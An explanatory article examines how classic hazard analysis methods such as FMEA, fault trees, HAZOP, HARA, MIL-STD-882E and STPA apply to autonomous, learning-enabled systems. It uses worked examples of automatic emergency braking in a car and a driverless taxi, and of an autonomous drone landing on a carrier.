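# Whether hazard analysis methods built for human-operated systems apply to autonomous, learning-enabled systems

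## What hazard analysis does and what changes when the operator is removed

Hazard analysis is a structured search for ways a system could cause harm, which engineers carry out before the harm occurs. The practice took shape after the Second World War in missile programmes and chemical plants, spread to aviation, nuclear power and cars, and is now required for approval in much of that work. Its standard methods were developed for machines that a person operates, or that carry out a few set actions while a person supervises. Engineers now apply the same methods to autonomous systems, which can make decisions without direct human control, often using a trained model. People disagree about how well the methods work for these systems, partly because they use words such as hazard, failure and autonomy in several senses.

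### Hazard, cause, failure and loss

Automatic emergency braking, a common feature of new cars, is a simple example of how these terms differ. A camera behind the windscreen films the road. A detector picks out the people and vehicles in each picture, and a short conventional program estimates the time to collision and applies the brakes if the driver has done too little. Suppose the detector is a neural network trained on a large set of labelled pictures. The car is then a learning-enabled system, meaning that at least one component got its behaviour from training on data (or, in other systems, from trial and reward) rather than from rules written by a programmer.

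A loss is the final harm, such as a pedestrian's death or a following car hitting the braking car from behind. The Eclipse Foundation, an open-source software organisation, reprints example losses ranging from loss of life to loss of customer satisfaction, along with advice that a loss should not refer to individual components or specific causes. A hazard is an earlier state of the system, or a set of conditions, that leads to a loss if the surroundings are unfavourable. For the braking system, one hazard is that the car is closing on a person with less road left than it needs to stop. The person may still jump clear, so a hazard can arise and end without a loss. The US Department of Defense's safety standard for military systems, *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), uses much the same scheme with different terms. In that standard, a hazard could lead to a "mishap", and a "causal factor" is a mechanism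 that triggers the hazard.

Failure is only one kind of cause, and it is the hardest term to apply to learned components. A component fails when it stops doing what its design calls for, as when a lens cracks or a brake line leaks. But a network trained on very few pictures of people wheeling bicycles across unlit roads may report nothing when it encounters one. The hazard is then present even though the camera, computer and brakes all work and the network's arithmetic is correct, so nothing has failed in the usual engineering sense.

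This problem predates machine learning. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), from the MIT group that promotes one of the newer methods, argues that losses in which every component works as designed are growing in number and importance, and that this changes the assumptions behind hazard analysis. One of its cases is the Texas City oil refinery, where poor corporate oversight and a habit of discouraging staff from reporting safety problems contributed to the loss.

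### How a hazard becomes a requirement

A hazard analysis covers much more than the machine. Conference slides from the NDIA, the US defence industry's association, list hardware, software, interfaces (including those with people), the intended use and the operating environment. Analysts also draw on accident data, lessons from similar systems, and what is known about the users' physical characteristics, knowledge and skills.

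Hazard analysis produces a list of hazards and their causes, with a judgement of the risk each hazard carries and a measure against it. Under MIL-STD-882E, risk combines the severity of a mishap with its probability. Developers must eliminate a hazard if they can. Otherwise, they reduce the severity or the probability, and an official with the proper authority accepts the remaining risk. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* page divides the work into eight elements, the last of which is managing risk for the rest of the system's life. MIL-STD-882E contains ten analysis tasks, including a preliminary hazard list and analyses of each subsystem, the whole system, and several systems working together.

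A safety requirement states, roughly, what a system must do to avoid a hazard. If the hazard is that the car approaches a person with too little road left to stop, then the car must begin to brake while enough road remains. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs v²/2a, about 12 metres, to stop. If detection and the build-up of brake pressure take 0.3 seconds, the car covers another 4 metres first. So the detector must report a pedestrian in the car's path by the time the gap has shrunk to 17 metres, which engineers can test on a track.

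With conventional software, engineers could also trace the requirement to particular lines of code. A neural network has no such lines, so they have to trace it to the training images, including how many showed unlit roads, how many showed bicycles and who labelled them. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, make this point about a braking system in which the learned part also chooses when to brake. They argue that the root cause of a bad decision can lie in the data collection, the training process or the structure of the model, and that engineers who observe only failures in operation may not find it.

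### Five methods and where they came from

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is the oldest of the methods in wide use. The US armed forces described a procedure for it in 1949, and NASA's contractors had adopted it by the early 1960s. The analyst lists the ways each component can fail, then traces the effects up to the whole system, usually considering one failure at a time.

In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts from one unwanted event, such as "no braking with a person ahead", and works back through AND and OR combinations of causes, often assigning probabilities to them. H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories developed the method in 1962 for the launch control system of the Minuteman missile, and civil aviation and nuclear power adopted it later.

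The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) grew out of a 1963 design review of a phenol plant at Imperial Chemical Industries in Britain, for which three people met three days a week for four months. A team applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "late" to each intended function to identify possible deviations, such as no flow, more pressure or, in the car, late braking. The team then asks what would follow from each one.

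Analysts use hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) for car electronics under the automotive standard ISO 26262, first published in 2011. They rate each dangerous situation for severity, exposure (how often the car is in it) and controllability (the chance that the driver or someone else nearby can still avoid the harm).

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the newest of the five. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed it in the 2000s, and its early uses included missile defence and spaceflight. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to apply the method. The analyst models the system as control loops and looks for commands that would be unsafe in some context, whether or not anything has failed.

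### Where delegation ends

In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2020) teaches STPA with a diagram of four layers: operations management at the top, then a human operator, then automated controllers, then the physical process. Without the operator, the diagram loses a layer, and someone or something else has to do the operator's work. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework, Volume I* (2008), a glossary for robots and drones from the US standards institute NIST, describes that work. In normal running, the operator supplies input at certain points. When something goes wrong, the operator works out what the problem is and solves it if possible. Handling problems is hard to hand over to a machine, because the problem may be one its designers never thought of.

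In practice the operator disappears by degrees. Kaloudi and Li (2021), in *Comparison of risk analysis approaches for analyzing emergent misbehavior in autonomous systems*, report a six-step scale from the US Navy's Office of Naval Research:

| Step | What the machine may do | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Human-operated | Report what it senses | Starts every action |
| Human-assisted | Add to the person's input, but never act without it (anti-skid brakes) | Supplies that input |
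| Human-delegated | Perform a limited control task (an autopilot that holds height) | Switches the task on and off |
| Human-supervised | Carry out many activities within its current orders | Gives permissions, watches, redirects |
| Mixed-initiative | Start actions by itself, on the basis of what it senses | Also starts actions, and regulates the machine's authority |
| Fully autonomous | Perform everything in its design, across all planned conditions | Nothing |

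In delegation, a person hands a defined action to a machine and remains responsible for supervising it. The human-delegated and human-supervised steps both fit that description, although the supervisor of a busy machine has much more to track than a pilot who has switched on an altitude hold. Delegation ends at mixed initiative, because from that step on the machine can start actions that nobody handed to it, and a person who did not expect an action is badly placed to supervise it.

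Emergency braking in an ordinary car is a delegated action. Unlike anti-skid brakes, it can act when the driver has not touched the pedal, but the driver is still in charge of the car. In a driverless taxi with the same camera, network and brakes, this function is fully autonomous. A list of component failures for the taxi's braking system would look just like the list for the car's, because the components are the same. But if the taxi's detector misses a pedestrian, there is no driver to see them, and if it reports a person who is not there, no driver can press the accelerator to override the braking.

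Such scales are useful when applied to one function at a time, though some experts would discard them altogether. Slides from the US National Academies quote the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, as having concluded in 2012 that "defining levels of autonomy is not useful". The slides add that autonomy has too many dimensions to fit on one line, and that it is better to identify what a person delegates. This is a good objection to treating the steps as a measurement of a whole system. A taxi may brake with no human involvement while a dispatcher picks its route, so it has no single level. Rating each function separately avoids this problem and shows what someone has delegated and what nobody has.

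### Autonomous, learned and adaptive

Autonomy concerns who makes the decisions, learning concerns how engineers obtained the system's behaviour, and adaptation concerns whether that behaviour changes in use. Each can occur without the others, though people often confuse them. A driverless metro train that follows hand-written rules is autonomous but not learning-enabled. A flight controller that retunes itself by a fixed formula when the aircraft loses part of a wing is adaptive, but uses no training data. If the manufacturer freezes the network's weights before sale, the braking detector is learned but not adaptive, because it will judge the same picture the same way throughout the car's life.

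The literature does not keep to these distinctions. Qi and colleagues define learning-enabled systems as ones that use machine learning "to continuously improve their performance over time". That definition would exclude the frozen detector, even though it has all the difficulties with data and training that they describe. In NIST's glossary, a fully autonomous system accomplishes its mission "while adapting to operational and environmental conditions", which could be mistaken for learning. The adapting meant there is what a drone does when it replans its route or hovers until it gets further instructions, and it leaves the drone's program unchanged.

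The confusion matters in practice because the remedies differ. Better training images don't help a rule-based vehicle whose problem is that it has no driver to catch its mistakes. Banning learning during use, which some engineers would regard as the cautious choice, doesn't make a network whose weights are fixed any easier to inspect.

### What the evidence has to answer

For any of the methods, old or new, there are three things to find out:

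1. Can analysts use it to find the hazards in decisions that no person supervises?
2. Can they use it to find hazards in behaviour that arises between agents, when each agent taken alone behaves acceptably?
3. Do its results stay valid when the system's behaviour changes after release?

The driverless taxi is an example of the first question. The second concerns emergent behaviour, which comes from interactions between parts or agents and cannot be found by examining any one of them alone. Kaloudi and Li give the example of traffic jams, which an analysis of individual drivers and cars cannot explain. Emergency braking could produce something similar in a close line of ten cars if each brakes correctly for the one in front, but a fraction of a second later and a little harder. The tenth car would not have enough room to stop, even though an inspection of its braking system would find no fault.

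The third question covers more than adaptation. For example, the manufacturer might retrain the detector on more night-time pictures and send the new version to every car. The network would then recognise bicycles in the dark, but it might be slightly worse at recognising small children in bright sun. It would not have learned in use, because its weights were frozen before and after the update. But the analysis that the engineers signed off would still describe the old detector, which the cars no longer use.

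Five kinds of evidence bear on these questions, each with different weaknesses. Researchers have analysed the methods' assumptions, which can reveal that a method has no place for some kind of hazard, though a good analyst may notice the hazard anyway. In controlled comparisons, people apply different methods to the same system and researchers count the hazards found, but a longer list is not necessarily better. Applications to working systems show that engineers can apply a method to a real design, but reveal less about what the engineers overlooked. Accident investigations show what somebody overlooked, but only for systems that have already done harm. The last kind of evidence is the judgement of practitioners, aviation authorities and standards bodies, who have seen more projects than any experiment could cover but also have long-standing habits and existing rules to defend.

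## Where the older methods count on a human operator

Each of the older methods has a step where the analyst relies on a person to catch the machine's errors. Only HARA has a score for this. In a fault tree, the person is one branch among many, and in an FMEA, the person is often the unstated reason a failure is rated easy to detect. The braking example can be used to estimate roughly how much the person contributes in these three methods. HAZOP also depends on people, but less obviously.

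### HARA without a driver

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) lists the classes for HARA's three ratings. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) through S1 (light or moderate injuries) and S2 (severe injuries, survival probable) to S3 (survival uncertain). Exposure runs from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high probability). Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) through C1 (simply controllable) and C2 (normally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

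The three classes together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous engineering. The mildest combinations are rated QM ("quality management"), which means ordinary quality control is enough.

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
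| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

The table's ratings follow from the sum of the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A and anything lower gives QM. A one-class change in controllability therefore counts as much as a one-class change in severity.

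Suppose the car fails to brake for a pedestrian at 50 km/h. An analyst might rate severity S3 because the pedestrian could die, and exposure E4 because a city car meets pedestrians on most trips. If an attentive driver would nearly always brake in time, C1 applies and the result is B, whereas in the driverless taxi C3 applies and the result is D. Abbaspour and colleagues expect this shift as automation increases. It can be large, since nine of the twelve combinations of severity and exposure come out as QM at C1 and only three do at C3.

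So HARA does respond to the driver's absence in the right direction, but it is less clear whether controllability still means anything. ISO 26262 lets passengers and people near the vehicle count as well as the driver. An annex suggests C1 where at least 99% of drivers or other road users could usually avoid the harm, and C2 where at least 90% could. A pedestrian's ability to jump clear can therefore count towards controllability. But a car at 50 km/h covers the last 17 metres in 1.2 seconds, and it is hard to believe that nine in ten pedestrians would notice it, understand that it was not going to stop, and get out of its way in that time. If the car instead brakes for a person who isn't there, the main danger is a collision from behind, and a following driver who has kept a two-second gap can usually stop. Other road users can make up for the missing driver in the second case but hardly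 at all in the first, so the analyst has to score controllability for each hazard rather than set it to C3 throughout.

Analysts may also confuse a driver's responsibility for controlling the car with their ability to do so. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm analysed a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on divided highways with clear lane markings. A perception system checks that the road qualifies. If it wrongly accepts a road, drivers may let go of the wheel just where the car needs them to steer. In their HARA, the engineers rated this hazard QM because the driver remains responsible for controlling the car. They then analysed the same feature under the SOTIF standard, which covers hazards that arise without any fault, and found a potentially unsafe situation with severity S2 and controllability C2. They assumed for this illustration that the remaining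 risk was too high, so it is weak evidence about real cars. But it does show a weakness in the QM rating, which relies on the driver's responsibility even though the driver's hands may be off the wheel.

### The driver as a branch of the fault tree

A fault tree for "no braking with a person ahead" has the driver under an AND gate. The detector must miss the pedestrian, and the driver must fail to brake as well. The analyst multiplies the rate of the first event by the probability of the second. The figures here are illustrative:

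| Backup for the detector | Calculation | No braking, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Driver who misses 1 in 10 | 0.001 × 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Independent monitor that misses 1 in 100 | 0.001 × 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| The same monitor, with 20% of misses shared | 0.001 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01) | about 0.0002 |

Removing the driver makes the event ten times as frequent. Adding a second neural network to monitor for pedestrians the detector misses would make the taxi ten times safer than the car with a driver, provided the two networks fail independently. But if the engineers trained both networks on similar data, and for 20% of the pedestrians the detector misses the monitor is certain to miss them too, the taxi is about twice as dangerous as the car with a driver.

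Multiplying the two miss probabilities is valid only if the misses are independent, meaning that the monitor is no more likely to miss a pedestrian the detector has missed than any other pedestrian. Civil aviation engineers address the same problem in hardware by doing a common cause analysis alongside the fault trees, looking for failures such as a burst fluid line or a bad batch of resistors that could disable both channels at once. For two networks, the common cause may be a gap in the training data. If neither training set included people wheeling bicycles across unlit roads, giving the monitor its own camera and computer won't make the misses independent.

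With 20% of misses shared, even a monitor that caught all the others would leave a rate of 0.0002 per hour. To match the driver, the shared fraction must fall to about 9%. Engineers can estimate this fraction by running both networks on the same test pictures and counting the joint misses, but they will not see joint misses in conditions that the test pictures also lack.

The driver is not fully independent of the camera either, because both perform poorly in the dark. If drivers miss 1 in 10 pedestrians overall but 3 in 10 on the unlit roads where the detector does worst, the true figure for the ordinary car could be close to 0.0003, and the taxi would again have the lower figure. A fair comparison needs the conditional probability of a miss for the driver as well as for the monitor.

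One remedy is to have the monitor check something other than the detector's answer. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for safety arguments for the British defence laboratory Dstl that divide a monitor into guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. The templates include a separate claim to justify combining the guards, where an engineer would have to argue for independence.

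Even a correctly drawn fault tree needs failure probabilities. In *Hazards in Advising Autonomy*, a study of collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft, Downes and Chung object that fault trees and related methods in the aviation guidelines require a known or estimated probability for every failure. The Department of Defense concedes in MIL-STD-882E that estimating this probability for a single software function is "difficult at best" and cannot rest on historical data. Some military analysts therefore assign a software error a probability of 1 unless an analysis supports a lower figure.

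Unlike other software, a trained detector comes with an error rate, which its developers measure on test data. But *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) warns that this estimate has only a statistical guarantee, and that the training set may not represent what the system will meet. The rate is also in the wrong units for a fault tree, which needs missed pedestrians per hour. The detector's rate is a share of pictures, and thirty pictures of the same pedestrian in one second are not thirty separate chances to see her. Engineers could measure the hourly rate by driving, but to show with 95% confidence that it is below 0.001, they would need about 3,000 hours without a miss, or about 300,000 hours for 0.00001, all in conditions like those in which the taxi will work.

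### FMEA: who detects the failure, and what counts as one

Many FMEAs end in a risk priority number, which is the product of scores for severity, occurrence and detection. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), which applies FMEA to text-to-image systems, has scales from 1 to 10 for occurrence and detection. A failure that people or tests would almost certainly catch gets a 1 for detection, and one that nobody is likely to catch gets a 10.

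A film of dirt on the windscreen in front of the braking system's camera might score 9 for severity and 3 for occurrence (again, illustrative scores). The car's driver looks through the same windscreen and would soon clean it, so the analyst gives it a 2 for detection, and the risk priority number is 9 × 3 × 2 = 54. In the taxi, nobody needs to look through the windscreen. If the detection score rises to 8, the risk priority number becomes 9 × 3 × 8 = 216. A team that starts with the highest numbers might leave the dirt until later when analysing the car, but would deal with it early for the taxi.

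Detection can also mean a test before release or a check that the car runs on itself, so it need not depend on a driver. SAE International's *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2026), the engineering society's current standard on the method, covers a supplement for faults that occur while the vehicle is in use, called FMEA-MSR (monitoring and system response). A program that tests the camera's pictures for blur could bring the taxi's detection score most of the way back down. But an analyst who copies the car's FMEA for the taxi could also copy its score of 2, because the worksheet may not record that this score depended on a driver.

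The scores also compress large differences. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) assigns probabilities to the scores. On its detection scale, a failure goes unnoticed less than once in 10,000 times at the best score and more than once in five at the worst. The probability differs by a factor of at least 2,000, but because the scale runs from 1 to 10, the risk priority number changes only tenfold. Losing the one person who would have noticed a failure can therefore increase the risk far more than it increases the risk priority number.

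Listing each component's failure modes, which comes before any scoring, is harder. For a network that runs exactly as built, the analyst can write "misses a pedestrian", but that entry covers everything from a child in bright sun to a man behind a bus, and there is no broken part to trace. Experience with earlier networks is also a poor guide. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* notes that training can produce a different result each time, even from the same data.

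The medical study concludes more optimistically that a machine-learning system fits "very smoothly" into an FMEA. It treats the system as one step in a generic clinical process, assumes that the data pipeline is more or less robust, and advises against reusing its scores. The study shows that an FMEA worksheet can include a learned component, but its assumption about the pipeline excludes much of what could go wrong with one.

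Engineers at Torc, a developer of driverless trucks, instead analyse the development pipeline. Torc's *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025) adapts process FMEA, which manufacturers use to examine the steps in making a part. For each stage of development, the team lists failure modes, their possible causes and the known remedies. Torc supplies a template with many of the entries already filled in. Failure has a clear meaning again, because a labeller who overlooks people with bicycles has made a mistake even if the resulting network has not malfunctioned. Detection now refers to checks that the developers make before release and does not involve a driver.

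When the analysis moves to the pipeline, a team can carry out every step properly and still end up with a network that fails to detect people in some situation nobody thought to photograph. The team also can't use a worksheet for the labelling stage to decide what the taxi should do when the detector is unsure. Torc presents the method as a way for machine-learning developers to assess risks and communicate them to safety staff, which is a more modest aim than finding every hazard of the vehicle. A follow-up, *The ML FMEA in Action* (2026), extends the pipeline, reports lessons from applications and describes the method as "proven". Such lessons are good evidence that teams can work with the method, but weaker evidence that it finds more hazards than the alternatives, which would need a controlled comparison.

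*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) uses FMEA after release to sort the failures of AI agents that process documents. It replaces the detection score with the breadth of the failure's impact, since the monitors have already detected whatever reaches the sorting stage. In 220 runs of a simulated audit, fixed rules sent 10,210 findings to automatic tracking and the 243 more serious ones to people. The researchers had also planted errors in some documents, but the monitors' results for those documents looked the same as for clean ones. The researchers attribute this to defects in how the system's parts fitted together, which hid the smaller errors. Ranking can't help with failures the monitors miss, and dropping the detection score removes the one place where an analyst would have recorded that a failure might go undetected.

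### HAZOP and the statement of intent

A HAZOP team can identify deviations, such as late braking, only if the system's design intent has been stated. According to *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022), the method's basic assumption is that problems arise only when the system departs from that intent.

HAZOP can still work without a human operator. Downes and Chung apply it to an unmanned aircraft that must avoid other traffic without help from air traffic control. They state the intent numerically, as a horizontal separation of at least 500 feet. They combine "no" with "avoidance manoeuvre" to describe an aircraft that fails to detect another and flies on, and they derive requirements for the collision avoidance system from this case. The same approach works for emergency braking, because engineers can use the 17-metre requirement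 to test whether braking is "late".

The difficulty begins inside the detector, because nobody wrote down what a person looks like. The engineers supplied labelled pictures instead, and these show what the detector should report only in cases that resemble them. The team may never have discussed whether it should report a child in a cardboard costume, or a life-size photograph of a footballer on the side of a van. They can decide such cases once somebody raises them, but applying the guide words won't reveal them. The network's inner layers have no design intent at all, because no designer specified what each one is supposed to do.

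HAZOP also depends on having the right people on the team. For air traffic services, Downes and Chung report advice to limit the team to five to seven participants, including users of the system and an expert in its operation. A driverless taxi's emergency braking has no such user. People who have driven ordinary cars can describe what pedestrians do, but they have no experience of how the detector processes a street scene, and engineers who know the network may know little about streets.

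Qi and colleagues respond with HILLS, a version of the method that divides the system into three levels. They illustrate it on an underwater robot that uses a camera and an object detector to find a dock.

At the system level, the method is ordinary HAZOP. The deviation "no action" in the flow of camera data could lead to an erratic path. The remedies, which cover jobs a pilot might otherwise have done, include a second, sound-based guidance system and a rule to keep a safe distance when uncertain.

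The next level covers the model's development, with nodes such as data collection and labelling. Some guide words change meaning here. "Less", which in a chemical plant might mean too little water, means too little data. Others are new, including "perturbed", for data that an attacker has altered, and "incapable", for data that nobody can label. The team calls a problem found at this level a latent hazard, because a wrong label cannot hurt anyone until the model acts on it. A team applying "less" to data collection for the braking detector would ask which kinds of pedestrian are scarce in the training pictures, and could find that people with bicycles are among them.

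The lowest level is the network itself. In a model with up to five layers, each layer is a node, and in larger models the analyst groups layers into blocks such as "feature extracting". The entries at this level give little detail. For example, an unsuitable setting causes "wrong extracting", which leads to "wrong outputs". Nobody has stated what would count as right, so the original difficulty returns where HILLS was supposed to deal with it. Qi and colleagues allow teams to stop at a higher level if they have found and mitigated all the hazards there, which seems sensible for most teams.

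The method's designers connect the levels by looking for shared guide words, so that "no localisation" at a lower level might explain "no action" at the top. They acknowledge that this works only when experts choose the same words. They also sketch a network of probabilities linking causes, threats and remedies, but its numbers are illustrative, and they describe its practical use as an open challenge. They carried out the case study themselves, and it covers only the robot's perception. It shows that a team can extend HAZOP to the data and the training process and get specific questions from it, but not that other teams would find the same hazards, or find more than they would with ordinary HAZOP.

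### MIL-STD-882E and the degree of control

The American military standard deals with the operator more directly than the other methods. Since analysts can't put a reliable probability on software failure, MIL-STD-882E has them grade software by how much control it has and how severe the mishap could be. The five software control categories amount to a scale of delegation:

| Category | What the software does | Criticality index if the mishap is catastrophic |
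|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no planned opportunity for anyone or anything to step in | 1 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with independent backups | 2 |
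| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but no action by the operator is needed to avoid a mishap | 3 |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over safety-significant hardware and supplies no safety information | 5 |

"Catastrophic" includes any mishap that could kill. The criticality index then determines the minimum work required. At index 1, developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and test the software in depth for safety. At index 2 they can skip the code analysis, and at index 3 they can skip the design analysis too. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires nothing.

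The driverless taxi's braking belongs in category 1. The ordinary car's could be in category 2 if its driver has time to step in. Both get index 1 because either could kill a pedestrian, so removing the driver doesn't change the index, though it moves the HARA rating from B to D. It would change the index one step down in severity, where category 1 still gives index 1 but category 2 gives index 2.

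Code analysis is therefore compulsory for the software with the most control, but it reveals little about a neural network. Nagy and Miller (2021), writing about US Navy weapons in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, call code analysis impractical for learned functions and propose bringing a person back into the task. They reason that human involvement lowers the function's criticality, so the code no longer has to be analyzed. To decide where to involve a person, they break a task into steps and judge whether people can observe, predict and direct the machine's actions at each one. They try this on delivery robots whose user can take over the steering, check the recipient by eye or cancel the delivery.

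This may well work for a delivery robot, because there is time to look at a screen. It works less well for mishaps that could kill, because the standard's matrix keeps the index at 1 if a supervisor can only intervene. The designer can avoid the code analysis only by reaching category 3, in which someone or something else completes the command. That change removes the analysis requirement but does not improve the network. An emergency brake that waited for a driver's approval would also use up much of its 1.2 seconds. People introduce hazards too. Seven of the 31 root causes of AI failure that Nagy and Miller list fall under operator trust or operator error, including overreliance and poor training.

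A programme can also skip the code analysis. The software's contribution to risk is then recorded as high, and the programme manager decides whether to pay for the missing analysis or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk. This at least documents that nobody could inspect the network.

The current edition, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1 Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), was published that September to meet a policy on reducing harm to civilians. Three weeks later, in a conference talk given in a personal capacity, *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, Green (2023) noted that the standard still had no guidance on machine learning. He quoted the cover letter of a 2021 draft successor, MIL-STD-882F, which stated that software hazard analysis had long rested on "the premise of deterministic software".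 That diagnosis does not quite fit a detector with frozen weights, which is as deterministic as any other program.

The 2021 draft had a separate, unfinished criticality matrix for AI. Green also described a proposal by Nagy for fourteen tasks covering requirements, architecture, algorithm design, code and testing. The number of tasks that apply depends on how much confidence the developers need. In October 2024 the Department of Defense reported that a technical group had identified 62 gaps in the existing standard. A joint working group was still considering whether to revise the standard, replace parts of it with references to civilian standards, or cancel it. MIL-STD-882F would go ahead only if that group recommended a revision and the Defense Standardization Council approved it.

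## Whether STPA's control loops fit a learned controller

STPA can be applied even when no component has failed and no person can step in. Analysts model the control loops, identify unsafe commands, and then work out why a controller might give one. The controller can be the driver of an ordinary car or the computer that replaces the driver in a driverless taxi, so in principle STPA suits autonomous systems better than older methods do. The last step is difficult when the controller is a trained network, because it may be impossible to write down an explanation for its decisions.

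### From losses to constraints

Leveson and Thomas use an airliner's wheel brakes to teach STPA. A computer can apply the brakes automatically after touchdown if the crew has armed it beforehand.

The analyst begins with the losses that stakeholders want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Each hazard describes the whole system, as in "aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground", rather than a single cause such as "brake failure". Leveson and Thomas suggest no more than about seven to ten hazards, which the analyst can split into narrower ones, such as too little deceleration on landing. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint. For instance, after landing, the aircraft must begin to slow within a set time and at a minimum rate, and engineers can fill in both numbers later.

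Next, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram in which commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards. The crew is at the top, the brake computer below it, and the brakes at the bottom. Every controller has a control algorithm for making decisions and a process model that represents the thing being controlled. The computer can't brake on landing unless its process model includes whether the aircraft has landed, so it needs feedback, such as a signal from switches that respond to weight on the wheels. Going through each controller's duties can expose missing feedback before the system is built. A command arrow in the diagram means only that one party can send a command to another, which may not carry it out.

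The third step is to find the unsafe control actions, which come in four types:

| Type | Example from the automatic brakes |
|---|---|
| Not given | No braking as the aircraft rolls along the runway after landing |
| Given | Braking during a normal takeoff, or braking harder on one side than the other |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | Braking that starts too long after touchdown |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Braking that ends before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

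Each entry has to name the context, since braking is dangerous only in some situations. Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete", but that claim covers only the ways a command can be wrong. The analyst still has to think of the contexts. The analyst records an unsafe command even when a backup exists, because STPA is a worst-case method and the backup may not work.

In the last step, the analyst looks for loss scenarios, which explain how a hazard could arise. A correct command may have no effect, as when the wheels skim over a wet runway. An unsafe command may result from a controller failure, a flawed algorithm, a bad order from another controller, or a wrong process model. For example, the measured wheel speed can briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid system is working. The computer could then register that the aircraft has stopped, and not brake, although the aircraft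 is still rolling. Each unsafe control action becomes a constraint on the controller, and each scenario suggests a requirement, such as checking the wheel speed against another measure of the aircraft's motion.

### Why people and software get the same treatment

Leveson and Thomas use the same diagram for all controllers. In a person, the process model is a mental model, and the control algorithm consists of procedures and decision-making habits. According to *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, the process model in software may consist of variables that the program uses to choose its commands.

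One of the handbook's accidents shows why this is useful. In 2012 a Tupolev airliner landed softly in Moscow in a crosswind, and its weight-on-wheels switches did not activate. As a result, the thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust to slow the aircraft, did not deploy. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. This drove the aircraft forwards until it hit a highway embankment. The software had the wrong information about whether the aircraft was on the ground, and the pilots were wrong about the reversers, so an analyst would have to study both the software and the crew to explain the accident.

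Two remarks in the handbook limit how far this applies to trained networks. Both people and software may assume that an order has taken effect when it hasn't, but Leveson and Thomas note that engineers can check an algorithm for this mistake more easily than they can check human thinking. They also write that systems theory, on which STPA rests, suits systems whose "basic design is known and changes are controlled". Neither remark fits a trained network well, because engineers know how they trained it but not the rule it learned.

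### The aircraft that aborts its landing

In *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, Bowers and Thomas illustrate the search for causes with a drone like the X-47B, which can land on an aircraft carrier. Its autonomous controller can abort a landing if conditions are bad. Aborting is normally the cautious choice, but it becomes an unsafe control action when fuel is too low.

The analyst asks why the controller would abort in that situation. One possible answer is that its process model, which holds what STPA calls the controller's beliefs, wrongly represents the crosswind as too strong for a landing. Its decision rule is to abort immediately in that case. The wrong belief comes from poor feedback. The designers thought a crosswind sensor redundant, so the software estimates the crosswind from the aircraft's sideslip, the angle between its nose and the oncoming air. It does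 this at altitude, where the wind may be quite different from the wind at the landing site. The rule also makes the aircraft abort before it has descended far enough for a better measurement, and gives the crosswind priority over the fuel.

A remote operator could still send a command to force the landing. But the operator has a report that the crosswind on the ground is acceptable, and a confirmation that the aircraft will land, which the software issued without considering the crosswind. The operator's screen doesn't show the controller's own crosswind estimate, so the operator expects a landing and has no reason to override anything until the aircraft aborts without warning. The natural response is to request another landing, which the controller will abort for the same reason while the fuel runs down.

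No component fails in this example. The sensors measure the sideslip correctly, the software follows its rule, and the operator acts sensibly on the information available. STPA still gives the analyst three repairs: measure the crosswind at the landing site, show the operator the controller's estimate, and reconsider which condition takes priority when fuel is low. When the pilot leaves the cockpit, there is still a person in the system, but that person knows less about what the aircraft is about to do.

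### When nobody can say why

The causes are easy to identify in the example because the controller follows a rule that an analyst can state. Suppose the engineers replace it with a neural network policy trained by reinforcement learning. During training, a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts the network's weights to collect more reward. The finished policy turns sensor readings into commands. It may have no variable for "crosswind too strong", and no line of code contains the rule about aborting.

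Much of the analysis still applies when the controller is learned. The hazards are the same, and aborting with too little fuel is still unsafe. The engineers chose the policy's inputs and can list them, so an analyst can still discover that there is no crosswind sensor. The analyst can find the gap in the operator's display just as easily.

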